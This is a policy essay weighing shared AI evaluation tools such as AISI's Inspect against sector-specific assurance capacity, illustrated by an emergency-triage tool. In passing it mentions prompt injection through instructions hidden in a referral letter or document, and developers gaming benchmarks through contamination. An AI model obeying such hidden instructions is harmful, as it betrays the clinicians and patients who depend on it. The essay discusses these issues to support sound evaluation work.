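# Public investment in AI evaluation and assurance: shared general tools or sector-specific capacity

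## What AI evaluation and assurance are, and two ways to fund them

Artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation is the planned testing of what an AI model or product does, how well it does it, and how safely. AI assurance is the wider work of measuring an AI product and communicating the evidence so that others can decide with good reason whether to rely on it. Developers do this work on their own products, buyers do some of it before signing a contract, and independent firms sell it as a service. Governments also pay for part of it.

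Public money for AI evaluation and assurance goes to general infrastructure and sector capacity. General infrastructure consists of test software, standard tests, computing power, measurement science and expert institutes that every sector can use. Sector capacity consists of the specialists, protected data, test sites, technically trained regulators and accident reporting systems that one field, such as medicine, finance or transport, needs to judge the AI it uses. People who agree that governments should spend more on testing AI can still disagree about which should come first.

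A hospital that wants to buy an AI tool for its emergency department encounters both. A nurse types in a new patient's age, symptoms and vital signs, and the tool suggests how urgently the patient needs care. Emergency staff call this sorting triage, and many departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale. The tool uses a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret and produce text. According to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, an evaluation of one such tool, a rating that is too low can delay treatment of a life-threatening illness, and one that is too high diverts staff from sicker patients. Trained nurses may also misjudge a substantial minority of cases, so the hospital is comparing the tool with imperfect human judgment.

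### Model, system and deployment

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface, so that people can use it. Deployment means putting the system into operational use, and the deployment environment includes that use and its technical and institutional setting.

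In the hospital, the model is a general-purpose language model, which can be used for many tasks in many sectors, so its developer may never have had triage in mind. The system is the triage product built on that model, including the supplier's instructions to the model, the nurse's screen, the link to the patient record and any filters the supplier has added. The deployment is the use of that product in a particular department, with its own nurses and patients, under conditions such as a crowded Saturday night.

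"The AI passed its safety tests" therefore means little until someone says which of these the testers examined. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay based on interviews with people who assess AI for a living, points out that one model can be used for customer service, clinical recommendations and financial underwriting, and can fail differently in each. The test set-up matters even for a single product. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), want every evaluation report to record the version of the system, the environment, the task, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the test to a real risk. A hospital that receives a score without these details cannot tell whether the supplier tested the product it is selling.

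### Tests, audits and assurance

A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, usually with a numerical score, which lets people compare models. For example, a benchmark could consist of a thousand written triage cases with agreed urgency levels. An evaluation may include a benchmark but is broader. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that a real evaluation involves defining the scope, choosing the methods, analysing the results and reporting them.

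Definitions of "evaluation" vary. The UK's cross-government testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, reserves "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the model inside it. Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation" for both models and systems, before or after deployment. Their broader definition is more useful for discussing spending because governments pay for both kinds of work.

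The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes three activities: measuring how a system functions, evaluating the risks against agreed standards, and communicating the result. The third is easy to overlook, but if the supplier runs excellent tests and keeps the results to itself, the hospital has no more reason to trust the product.

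An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or a system meets set standards, policies or procedures. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish audits from assurance by scope, timing and purpose. They use "audit" to mean a review of outcomes, usually after deployment, that aims to find what is wrong. Assurance also covers how people built and run the system, continues throughout its life, and aims to improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance. For the hospital, an audit might check the product against data-protection rules, while assurance would also cover how the supplier chose its training data and who monitors the tool after launch.

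If the hospital hires an outside firm to do this, it must also judge the firm. Professional certification applies to a person's skills, process certification to a particular method, and accreditation to a whole organisation. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government chose to start with professional certification because it considered the market too young for the other two. It also reported that assurance firms struggle to get the information they need from the companies they examine.

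Local validation means testing a system on the data, staff and workflow of the place that will use it. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) did part of this at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* They took 39,375 emergency cases from June 2024 to July 2025, removed identifying details, turned each case into a short English description, and gave the descriptions to seven language models with the same instruction. They then compared each model's urgency level with the one the hospital's physicians had assigned at the time.

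The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. DeepSeek v3.1 scored highest at 0.467, which the researchers class as moderate, and GPT-5 Instant scored lowest at 0.176. When predicting which patients the physicians would admit, GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the admissions. Qwen 3 identified about 79%, but it also predicted admission for roughly 43% of the patients the physicians did not admit.

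The models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what a hospital could buy now. The study's design also has limits that newer models would not fix. Nedos and colleagues measured the models' agreement with physicians but did not follow the patients to see who was right. No nurse used the tools, so the study tested them on a hospital's data but not with its staff or in its workflow. *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine*, a narrative review, makes the general point that good results on past emergency cases are not equivalent to prospective clinical validation, in which researchers test a tool on new patients as they arrive.

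### What each kind of money pays for

Test software is the most familiar part of general infrastructure. Fathom names two open-source packages, HELM and Inspect, that any evaluator can use. Computing power matters because a language model can give different answers to the same input, so testers must run each case repeatedly. Measurement science is the least visible part and possibly the least developed. According to Fathom, in many areas nobody yet knows how to measure a system that is variable, opaque and dependent on its setting.

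Expert institutes bring these parts together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2026)) launched a programme in July 2026 in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data, with common metrics and scoring. The data must be unseen because a model can do well on familiar cases without having learned anything general. For example, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* reports that a model called URGENTIAPARSE scored a perfect 1.0 on its training cases and about 0.5 in validation.

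The Greek study illustrates what sector capacity consists of. It required a local ethics committee's approval, access to patient records, a manual check that no record identified anyone, and the judgements of 25 emergency physicians who receive triage training every year. A public benchmark could not have supplied any of these. A sector also needs testbeds, where staff can try a tool under controlled conditions, and regulators with enough technical staff to interpret the results. Incident reporting, in which organisations document and share failures, lets one hospital learn from another's mistakes. Some sectors had much of this before language models arrived. Martin Cooper, summarising a UK government report for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, places financial services, life sciences and connected vehicles furthest ahead because they already had safety and compliance regimes.

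Shared tools and sector-specific capacity overlap. A benchmark of triage cases, for example, uses both shared software and clinical knowledge. Casper and colleagues list incident reporting among the needs common to every policy area they cover, although a hospital's reports make most sense to other hospitals. Kim and colleagues tried one assurance procedure on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency, and found problems specific to each. Two trials and six expert interviews are thin evidence, but they suggest that different sectors can use the same method even if its findings are specific to each setting.

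### Eight questions for the hospital

Before it buys, the hospital needs answers to questions of quite different kinds.

| Question | What it takes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone manipulate the model, for instance with instructions hidden in a referral letter? | General test | Testers can attack the model without patient data |
| Does it give the same urgency level when a nurse enters the same case twice? | General test | Repeated runs on any fixed set of cases show the variation |
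| Does it invent symptoms, or drop them, when it condenses a note? | Both | Shared tools can count the errors; clinicians must say which ones are dangerous |
| Does it miss sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in this hospital's patients? | Sector work | The evidence lies in local records and confirmed diagnoses |
| Does it rate some groups as less urgent than others with the same symptoms? | Both | Methods for measuring bias are general; data on the patients are not |
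| Do nurses over-trust it? | Sector work | Someone has to observe nurses using it |
| Is it still safe after the supplier updates the model? | Both | A central retest can detect a change; the hospital must see what the change does to its own cases |
| Who is liable if the tool passes its tests and a patient dies? | Sector work | Lawyers, insurers and health regulators must settle this, and no test can |

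Some of these entries are debatable. Manipulation is the clearest case for a general test, but the supplier's link between the model and the patient record may create a vulnerability that a test of the model alone would miss. The hospital's technical staff would still have to check that link.

Over-trust, which Bengio and colleagues call automation bias, is the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. It is harder to study from outside because it depends on the nurses and their working conditions, so scoring the model will not reveal it.

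Evaluating bias needs both kinds of work. Nedos and colleagues could not check for differences between ethnic groups because the hospital did not record ethnicity. Even with those records, agreement with physicians would not have ruled out bias, because a tool that matched biased staff would score well and repeat their bias. The researchers cite evidence that Black and Hispanic patients often receive less urgent ratings than White patients, and *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, an assessment of language models for emergency triage, lists cognitive bias as a known weakness of human triage.

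Any answer may stop being true when the system is updated. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* says public bodies should retest whenever the model, its data or the surrounding software changes, so the hospital faces a recurring cost. Liability may be the hardest of the eight. Fathom calls the question of who pays when an independently evaluated system causes harm "almost entirely unresolved". But Fathom is arguing for a stronger assurance profession, and lawyers in a given country might consider the question more settled.

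### What the dispute is about

Governments already fund both shared tools and sector-specific capacity. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists support for the science of measuring and evaluating models alongside several domain-specific efforts. The dispute is whether, given what exists now, another £11 million (the size of the UK's AI Assurance Innovation Fund) would do more good in shared tools or in a sector. The option that matters more overall may not be the better use of that extra money. For example, sector capacity could matter more overall, but the money could still be better spent on a shared tool that nobody has built and that the sector needs to use its specialists well.

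Whether to fund shared tools or sector capacity is a separate question from whether AI law should be general or sectoral. Law assigns duties and powers, and spending gives people the means to carry them out. The UK government combined sectoral regulation with general spending. It left existing regulators to interpret five broad principles in their own fields, and it set up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to build tools for assessing advanced AI whatever its use. A parliament could do the opposite by passing one AI law for the whole economy and giving its testing budget to hospitals and vehicle test tracks. The two questions overlap in one respect, because a regulator's power to demand data or inspect a product is part of sector capacity, and money alone cannot create it.

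Where the next pound should go turns on four questions.

1. How well do general results transfer? Transfer is the degree to which a general test result predicts performance or harm in a particular sector. The hospital would like to know whether a model's score on a public set of triage cases says anything about its record on sepsis in its own patients.
2. What holds a sector back? A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits the result, so that more of the other inputs adds little. The hospital might lack test software, or clinicians with the time to use it, or lawful access to its own records for testing.
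3. Which risks cross sector lines? If hospitals, banks and transport operators all rely on one model, the same fault can appear in all of them at once, which is called correlated failure.
4. What would go unfunded without public money? Additionality is the extent to which public spending pays for something that would not otherwise have happened. A triage supplier may have commercial reasons to pay for some of the hospital's tests itself, and a grant for those tests would then add little.

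## The case for funding shared general tools first

Supporters of funding shared tools first argue that hospitals, banks and transport operators all need to run a model many times, record its answers and score them, so it makes little sense for each to pay for its own tools to do this. If a government pays for the common tools once, each sector can spend its own money on what only it can supply, such as clinical judgement or accident records.

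Supporters of funding shared tools first give five reasons. Private firms undersupply test tools. Building a tool once costs less than building it in every sector. When a developer fixes a fault in a model, the fix reaches every product built on that model. Scarce experts achieve more when they work together. And only a well-funded central body can get access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before release. The arguments about supply and cost are stronger than the ones about experts and access.

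### Why private firms build too few tests

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. A published benchmark is close to a public good. If a bank uses a public test of whether models invent facts, a hospital can use it too, and neither has to pay its developers. The developers bear the whole cost and receive a small part of the benefit.

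Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn this into a formal model. Investment, I, raises a benchmark's validity, B, which is roughly how well its scores separate better models from worse ones. Validity has a value to society, V(B), and investment has a cost, C(I). Society does best when spending continues until the last pound brings in a pound of value:

V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private producer captures only a fraction of that value, α, and stops earlier:

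α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Suppose the producer captures a fifth of the total benefit from its spending (α = 0.2). It stops spending when its last pound earns back one pound, but that pound produces five pounds of benefit for society as a whole. More spending would benefit society, but the producer has no commercial reason to do it.

How much this matters depends on α, which Esposito and Zhang assume is below 1 but do not measure. AI companies pay for some public benchmarks, so the shortfall is not total. Esposito and Zhang reply that companies also have an incentive to choose tests that favor their own models. If they are right, the market could produce plenty of benchmarks but too few independent ones. This lack of independence seems a better reason for public funding than a simple shortage, because a company cannot easily provide tests that are independent of it.

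### What poor test tools cost in 2002

Ordinary software has had a similar shortfall. *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), a study by the research institute RTI for NIST, estimated what inadequate test tools, methods and metrics cost the US economy. NIST argued in its summary that testing methods have "a strong infrastructure character", because buyers will trust a claim of higher quality only if it rests on a generally accepted test. Firms rushing to release products invest too little in such common methods.

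RTI surveyed software developers and users in two sectors and compared their costs with those in two hypothetical scenarios. In both scenarios, programmers make as many mistakes as before, but the mistakes are found earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. In the ideal scenario, developers find every bug at the stage where it arises. No real tool could do that, so RTI added a "feasible" scenario. For this one, developers estimated what better tools would save them, and users estimated what they would save if their software had half as many bugs.

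| | Transport manufacturing | Financial services |
|---|---|---|
| Software studied | Design and product-data software for cars and aircraft | Electronic data interchange, clearinghouse, router and switch software |
| Respondents | 10 developers, 179 users | 4 developers, 98 users |
| Annual cost against the ideal | $1.84 billion | $3.34 billion |
| Feasible annual saving | $0.59 billion | $1.51 billion |
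| Users' share of the cost, from the dollar figures | About 80% | About 30% |

RTI then applied the cost per employee in these sectors to the rest of manufacturing and services. That gave a national cost of $59.5 billion a year, about 0.6% of GDP. Feasible improvements would save $22.2 billion of that cost.

The national figure rests on weak evidence. The estimate of $2.3 billion in developers' costs in finance is based on four developers, and the feasible savings are respondents' guesses about tools they did not have. The extrapolation also treats two sectors as a guide to all the others, although the two differ sharply from each other in who bears the cost. But RTI left out failures of critical software that kill people or cause other catastrophes, so the true cost could have been higher. The study offers some support for common tools, because more than half of the finance total came from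 software in routers and switches, which other sectors also use. It supports the claim that weak test infrastructure was expensive, but RTI did not compare a shared tool with separate sector tools, so the study does not show who should have built better infrastructure.

NIST has since published a contractor report, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), that outlines a more rigorous way to measure whether an AI standard achieves anything. The report does not necessarily reflect NIST's views. RTI asked people to imagine what would have happened otherwise, whereas Lane would look for a real comparison group. As an invented example, suppose serious AI errors fall from 10 to 6 per thousand cases in hospitals that adopt a common testing standard, and from 10 to 8 in similar hospitals that do not. The standard accounts for a reduction of 2 per thousand, since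 the other 2 would have happened anyway.

Lane warns that organisations that volunteer for a standard may already differ from the rest, and that a measure of error meant for every sector may need different justification in each. The second point is a problem for advocates of general tools, since a common measure could capture the wrong thing in a particular sector. Nobody has yet applied her approach to standards of any kind, so it offers a method but no estimate of what AI standards are worth.

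### How Inspect works

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Inspect, the main example of a shared tool in this debate. AISI uses the software for many of its own tests and open-sourced it in May 2024. AISI is a research organisation inside the UK government that tests leading AI models before and after release, advises policymakers in the UK and allied countries, studies safeguards and gives grants to outside researchers.

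AISI's *Inspect* guide divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer, and each run produces a log. A test of the hospital's triage model would have the same three parts.

1. The dataset is a table of cases. One column holds the input, here a written description of a patient, and another holds the target, here the urgency level that experienced staff agreed on.
2. The solver puts each case to the model and collects the answer. The simplest solver only passes on the text. Others prompt the model to reason step by step, give it tools, or ask it to criticise its first answer.
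3. The scorer compares the answer with the target. Matching text is enough for an urgency level from one to five. For a written explanation, a second call to a language model can do the grading.
4. The log records what happened in each case, so that a person can open a wrong answer and see how it came about.

The tester names the model in the command that starts the run, so testing a rival's model on the same cases mostly means changing that name. Inspect can also run models on the hospital's own machines, which matters when the cases come from patient records.

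Logs of test runs can reveal problems that scores don't show. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 such records and found quality problems, including models that refused the task and faults in their use of tools. A triage model that refuses to answer might get the same score as one that mistakes sepsis for a cold, but a hospital using the model would want to know which problem it had.

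A sector body can add its own test to Inspect Evals, the library of ready-made tests that accompanies Inspect. Suppose a college of emergency physicians has written a triage evaluation. It puts the code in its own public repository, then submits a short file that describes the test and points to one exact version of the code. Automated checks confirm that the version exists and that the name is not taken. An AI reviewer then checks that the code defines a dataset and a scorer, matches its description and does nothing malicious. Once a maintainer accepts the entry, anyone can download that version and run it. If the college changes its cases, it submits the new version the same way.

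Because the repository must be public, the college could publish the code with invented patients, but not identifiable records. Publishing even invented cases has a drawback, because they are then no longer unseen data. A hospital that wants to keep its cases secret can still use Inspect privately without listing anything.

Inspect's users so far are mostly specialists in frontier models. AISI reported in June 2026 that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had dropped its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial, and that METR, another evaluator, had built its testing platform on Inspect. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also runs its evaluations on Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to the code, and the library holds over 200 tests. Apollo argues in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that "the more developers are using the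 same framework, the more the benefits will compound".

This is good evidence that evaluators with the skill to build their own tools would rather share one. It is weaker evidence about sectors, since AISI names no hospital, bank or transport regulator among the users. The closest case is HealthBench, a medical test. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* page, OpenAI researchers developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and someone later adapted it to run on Inspect. A general tool can evidently run a sector's test, but the shared software did not reduce the need for physicians to write it.

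### The arithmetic of building once

AISI argues that before there was a common library, evaluators kept their versions of benchmarks "siloed inside many separate organisations, leading to duplicated work". An invented example shows how quickly duplication adds up. A shared tool costs 10 million to build and 0.5 million to adapt for each sector, while a separate tool costs 4 million per sector. For n sectors, the shared route costs 10 + 0.5n million and the separate route costs 4n million.

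| Sectors | Shared tool | Separate tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 million | 8 million |
| 3 | 11.5 million | 12 million |
| 12 | 16 million | 48 million |

Sharing a tool is cheaper than funding each sector separately once three sectors use it, and with twelve sectors it costs a third as much. These savings depend on the cost of adapting the tool. If adaptation cost 3 million per sector, sharing would only break even at ten sectors, and with twelve it would save 2 million out of 48.

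Which figure is more accurate depends on what counts as the tool. Adapting software that runs and scores tests is probably cheap, but a hospital has to pay for patient records, ethics approval and the judgements of emergency physicians whether or not it shares the software. The arithmetic is therefore a strong argument for shared software but has almost no bearing on sector data.

Supporters also apply the cost argument across countries. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the AI site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), argues that companies can operate across borders more cheaply if jurisdictions rely on much the same evaluations, even where one government requires testing and another leaves it voluntary. It adds that lower costs would help new firms enter the market. The post gives no figures for either effect, and it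 carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the OECD's.

The roadmap is more balanced than that argument might suggest. Its five steps are to balance standardisation with customisation, test throughout a system's life, build a supply of qualified examiners, fit tests to each organisation's role and setting, and develop evaluations through a process open to industry, government, academia and civil society. Under the roadmap, a company deploying a model may need different tests from the company that built it. Someone could accept all of this and still fund common tools first, reasoning that customisation is easier when common tools already exist.

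### Faults, experts and early access

Suppose a tester discovers that instructions hidden in a document can override a model's original instructions. If the developer fixes the fault in the model, a hospital's triage product becomes safer, and so may a bank's loan assistant and a rail operator's help desk that use the same model. The three sectors' regulators don't each have to find the fault. One developer's work can also save many customers money. NIST's 2002 study offers some support for this by analogy, because software users bore about 60% of the national cost that RTI estimated.

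The hospital benefits from the repair only if the fault lies in the model rather than in something the supplier added, the developer acts on the finding, and the supplier moves to the corrected model. Even then, the hospital has to retest its own product, as it would after any update.

Part of the argument about experts is that dividing them among sectors could leave each team too small to be useful. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Divided among twelve sectors, they would form teams of about eight, and each team would need its own way to run untrusted code safely, keep records of its use of companies' models, and host large models on powerful computers. AISI says that most teams attempting serious evaluation build this infrastructure from scratch. In June 2026 it published the Engineering Playbook, a guide to its own infrastructure, along with some of the code.

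Evaluators lack subject expertise as well as AI expertise. Esposito and Zhang examined pay for over 1,000 legal, medical, engineering and financial professionals who did AI training and evaluation work through micro1, a commercial platform. The pay premium over a worker's main job was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This is limited evidence from one platform, but it is consistent with a shortage of people who can write difficult tests. Many of those people are doctors, lawyers and engineers who also understand how AI models fail. A central institute can pool software engineers and statisticians, but it has no special access to practitioners such as emergency physicians.

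Central bodies' clearest advantage at present is access to models before release. AISI has early access to leading models and, it says, privileged access to companies' development approaches. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that CAISI has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Evaluators without such access can find a fault only after the developer has decided to release the model. Companies have reasons to limit how many evaluators get early access, since an unreleased model is a valuable secret.

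A central body need not be the only one with access to models. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, favour a large role for public institutes where a test needs classified information, tight security or strong independence from AI companies. They also point out that this route is expensive and does little to encourage other evaluators, and that much of the expertise is in private firms. They suggest widening access through measures such as special research interfaces, work on a company's own servers, and a legal duty on companies to admit particular outside evaluators. Sector regulators might gain access in the same ways. Early access to the model is also less useful to the hospital than to AISI, because the triage product the hospital wants to test may not exist until months after the model's release.

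### Benchmarks wear out

Critics object that general benchmarks do not last. A benchmark saturates when most leading models score near the top, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Esposito and Zhang note that models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within eighteen months of its introduction. Contamination, the leak of test questions into training data, further shortens a benchmark's useful life. Even an excellent benchmark could be nearly useless two years after a government pays for it.

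Supporters can accept all of this and answer that upkeep is what needs funding. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a benchmark loses a fraction δ of its validity each year and regains an amount A through new questions:

validity next year = (1 − δ) × validity this year + A

If δ were 0.4, a benchmark that received a single grant and no new questions would keep 60% of its validity after one year, 36% after two and about 22% after three. To maintain its validity, its owners would have to replace 40% of the questions every year. This would become more expensive over time, since testing better models takes harder questions, which fewer people can write. Esposito and Zhang call for continuing public or quasi-public funding, independent governance, secrecy for questions in use, and openness about procedures. Keeping questions secret requires a permanent custodian, which a short project cannot provide.

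The software that runs the tests stays useful longer than the questions, because Inspect can run a new dataset when an old one is no longer useful, but it still needs maintenance. On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals, the library of ready-made tests, stopped accepting new test code into its own package. Its *About the Register* page explains that with more than 120 evaluations, the maintainers could no longer keep up quality and compatibility in one place. Contributors now maintain their own code, and the library lists it. A sector body that adds a test would therefore have to keep paying for upkeep after spending the 0.5 million for adaptation in the earlier example. Sharing may still be cheaper. If annual upkeep cost a fifth of the original outlay, twelve sectors would pay a total of 3.2 million a year for the shared tool and 9.6 million for separate ones.

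*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve AI evaluation projects concerned with African languages, institutions or users. All of them ran on time-limited resources, and one benchmark, IrokoBench, depended on five separate short-term sources of computing support. None of the projects documented having its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, although Kenya's AI Safety Institute had the team and the mandate. The paper concludes that project grants can pay for good individual evaluations, but that the ability to evaluate tends to end with the grant. The twelve projects were chosen from published work and don't cover every such effort, but the conclusion is plausible because testing new models requires a team that remains in place after a grant ends.

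The same study also describes a possible risk of centralising. In July 2025, Singapore and the UK led an international test of AI agents, and Kenya's institute contributed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The published records do not show Kenya running any models, and the scoring and analysis used the leaders' instruments. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues cannot show that the division of labour caused those errors, but they argue that access without control can leave a participant dependent on whoever owns the infrastructure.

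A health regulator that sent its triage cases to a central institute could be in much the same position, with no say over which errors count as dangerous and no way to repeat the test. More hardware would not necessarily help. One of the twelve projects, a study of fetal ultrasound, needed only one consumer graphics card, but the African hospitals that supplied the scans lacked the expertise and authority to run the evaluation. Open software such as Inspect reduces this risk more than a central testing service would, provided the regulator has staff who can use it.

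## The case for funding assurance capacity in each sector first

Shared software is of little use to a regulator that has nobody to run it or to decide which errors are dangerous. Supporters of funding sector capacity first believe that many regulators and hospitals lack these staff. They argue that clinicians, engineers, access to records and legal powers are in short supply, and that a new general benchmark provides none of them.

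### The bottleneck argument

Their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an AI product is safe depends on what people use it for and where they use it.
2. The evidence of its safety therefore has to come from the sector that uses it.
3. Hospitals, professional bodies, regulators and other sector organisations hold the data, expertise and legal powers that produce such evidence.
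4. These organisations are short of money and staff.
5. More general tools therefore leave the limiting step untouched, and the next pound should go to the sectors.

The claim that safety depends on use is mainly conceptual, because it concerns what "safe" means. A triage tool that is safe as a second opinion may be dangerous as the only opinion, and this is clear without an experiment. The claims about who holds the data and who lacks staff are empirical, and they could be true of medicine but false of finance. The claim that the evidence must come from the sector is partly conceptual and partly empirical, because it follows from the first claim only if general tests miss most of what varies between uses.

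A sector may also be too broad a unit, since two hospitals can differ greatly in their patients, staffing and software. If the setting that matters is a single emergency department, a national health programme could be almost as remote from it as a central AI institute.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, which is that general tools cannot reduce the amount of scarce sector work. Suppose, as an invented example, that the number of triage products a health regulator can assess in a year is

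N = min(S, C ÷ h, D)

Here S is the number of products the regulator's software can test, C is the number of hours its clinicians have available, h is the number of clinician hours each product takes, and D is the number of products for which it can lawfully access patient records. With S = 200, C = 1,200, h = 100 and D = 20, the regulator can assess 12 products. Doubling the software's capacity would not raise that number. Paying for another 800 clinician hours would raise it to 20, where access to records becomes the limit. But a shared tool that identified doubtful answers, cutting clinicians' work to 60 hours per product, would also raise it to 20.

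The bottleneck argument is therefore a strong case against funding tools that only add testing, but a weak one against funding tools that save experts' time. It can also fail if money doesn't relieve the shortage of experts. For example, a regulator that hires its clinicians from the nearest hospital only moves the shortage to that hospital.

### Safety and the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that safety depends on context. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email might say that a deadline is close and ask the reader to look at a document. Nothing in that text is malicious, because the harm is in the web page behind the link, which the language model that wrote the email has no access to. A model that reliably refused to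 write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse ordinary emails too.

They conclude that testing the model alone cannot show that nobody will misuse it. Most defences should be placed at the point of attack, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, should give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. Outside organisations should lead it, since a developer has little reason to look hard for misuse it cannot prevent.

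This is a good argument against treating a model's test results as a safety certificate, but it gives weaker support for spending on sectors, because an email scanner protects a bank and a hospital equally well. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim primarily to misuse, and think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They exclude over-reliance on flawed medical advice altogether, and say that for such harms "studying models makes sense". The hospital's triage tool resembles that case more than it resembles phishing, so citing the essay's title against general tests of medical AI goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

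Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This view is fairly close to that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept a few exceptions, such as models that generate sexual images of children. Both positions are compatible with the modest version of the premise, that a general test is rarely enough, but that version does not show that general tests are a poor use of money.

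Narayanan and Kapoor's longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also argues that AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and people's adoption of those applications advance at different speeds. It expects transformative effects to take decades. Before a new capability changes much, someone has to build a product, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators have to be satisfied. These steps should be slowest in safety-critical fields such as medicine. If so, sectors have time to build their own testing capacity, and money spent on it will still be useful when today's models are obsolete.

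UK social work departments, however, are adopting AI transcription tools rapidly, according to Eichler (2026) in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*. Researchers interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils and found no clear consensus on appropriate use in work that the law requires councils to do. Evaluation was limited and focused on efficiency. This counts against the prediction of slow adoption but supports sector funding, because departments adopted the tools before there was an agreed way to judge them.

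Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026) that slow adoption of AI does not hold back attackers. A criminal can use a new model without retraining staff or getting a regulator's approval. They propose investing in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and name schools, hospitals and power grids among the places that cannot now defend themselves. They also accept that voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. A warning from a central institute would help a hospital only if it had a security team to act on it.

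### The Ada Lovelace Institute and AISI

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body funded by the Nuffield Foundation, made the most direct case for moving UK work on AI assurance towards individual sectors. Its essay *Safety first?* (2024), published six months after the UK set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI), argues that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI products are safe.

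Ada gives three reasons. Developers can game the tests by training a model on the questions or choosing which tests to report. Small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a test of one version may reveal little about the version people use. And safety "is not an inherent property that can be evaluated in a vacuum", because it depends partly on how people behave around the product. Ada contrasts this with medicine, where regulators know roughly how doctors will use a new drug and can weigh its benefits against its risks. Regulators won't approve a cancer drug that does no harm but doesn't work. A general safety test of a language model doesn't weigh benefits against risks in this way, because nobody has yet said what the model is for.

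Ada wanted AISI to work with "empowered and resourced sectoral regulators" on testing products in particular settings. It also wanted laws that would let AISI and those regulators demand access to models and training data, and block unsafe releases. Ada says that established safety-driven regulatory systems typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and suggests that levies on industry may have to cover some of this. At that rate, the £11 million in the UK's AI Assurance Innovation Fund would run one such system for about 40 days. The £100 million is a round figure for mature systems, and a small team inside an existing regulator would cost far less, but the comparison suggests that funding sector regulators can take much more money than is now on offer.

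*Under the radar?* (2024) provides fuller evidence. Between January and April 2024, Ada's researchers interviewed 16 experts from model developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society organisations, and reviewed the literature on testing foundation models (another name for general-purpose models). They concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot on their own establish that a model, or a product built on it, is safe in real conditions. Evaluators also struggled to access models and data, and interviewees reported that results did not always change what companies released.

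These experts were well placed to describe the limits of evaluation, but less so to say how many staff a transport regulator lacks. The report bases its case for sector capacity more on their knowledge of those limits than on knowledge of staffing.

Its recommendations support both sector-specific capacity and general infrastructure. Ada asks for tests that respond to the needs of specific regulators, and for new powers so that regulators can act on the results. It also asks funders to support the basic science of evaluation, including methods that explain why a model behaves as it does, and it wants certification schemes for outside assessors.

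AISI has since answered part of the criticism. In May 2024 Ada cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access it had requested. AISI now says it has such access, and its reviews of test transcripts address some of Ada's doubts about bare scores. AISI has also moved a little closer to commercial products. techUK, the trade body for UK technology companies, says in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* that AISI and the National Physical Laboratory are central to the measurement work of a new government-backed assurance consortium.

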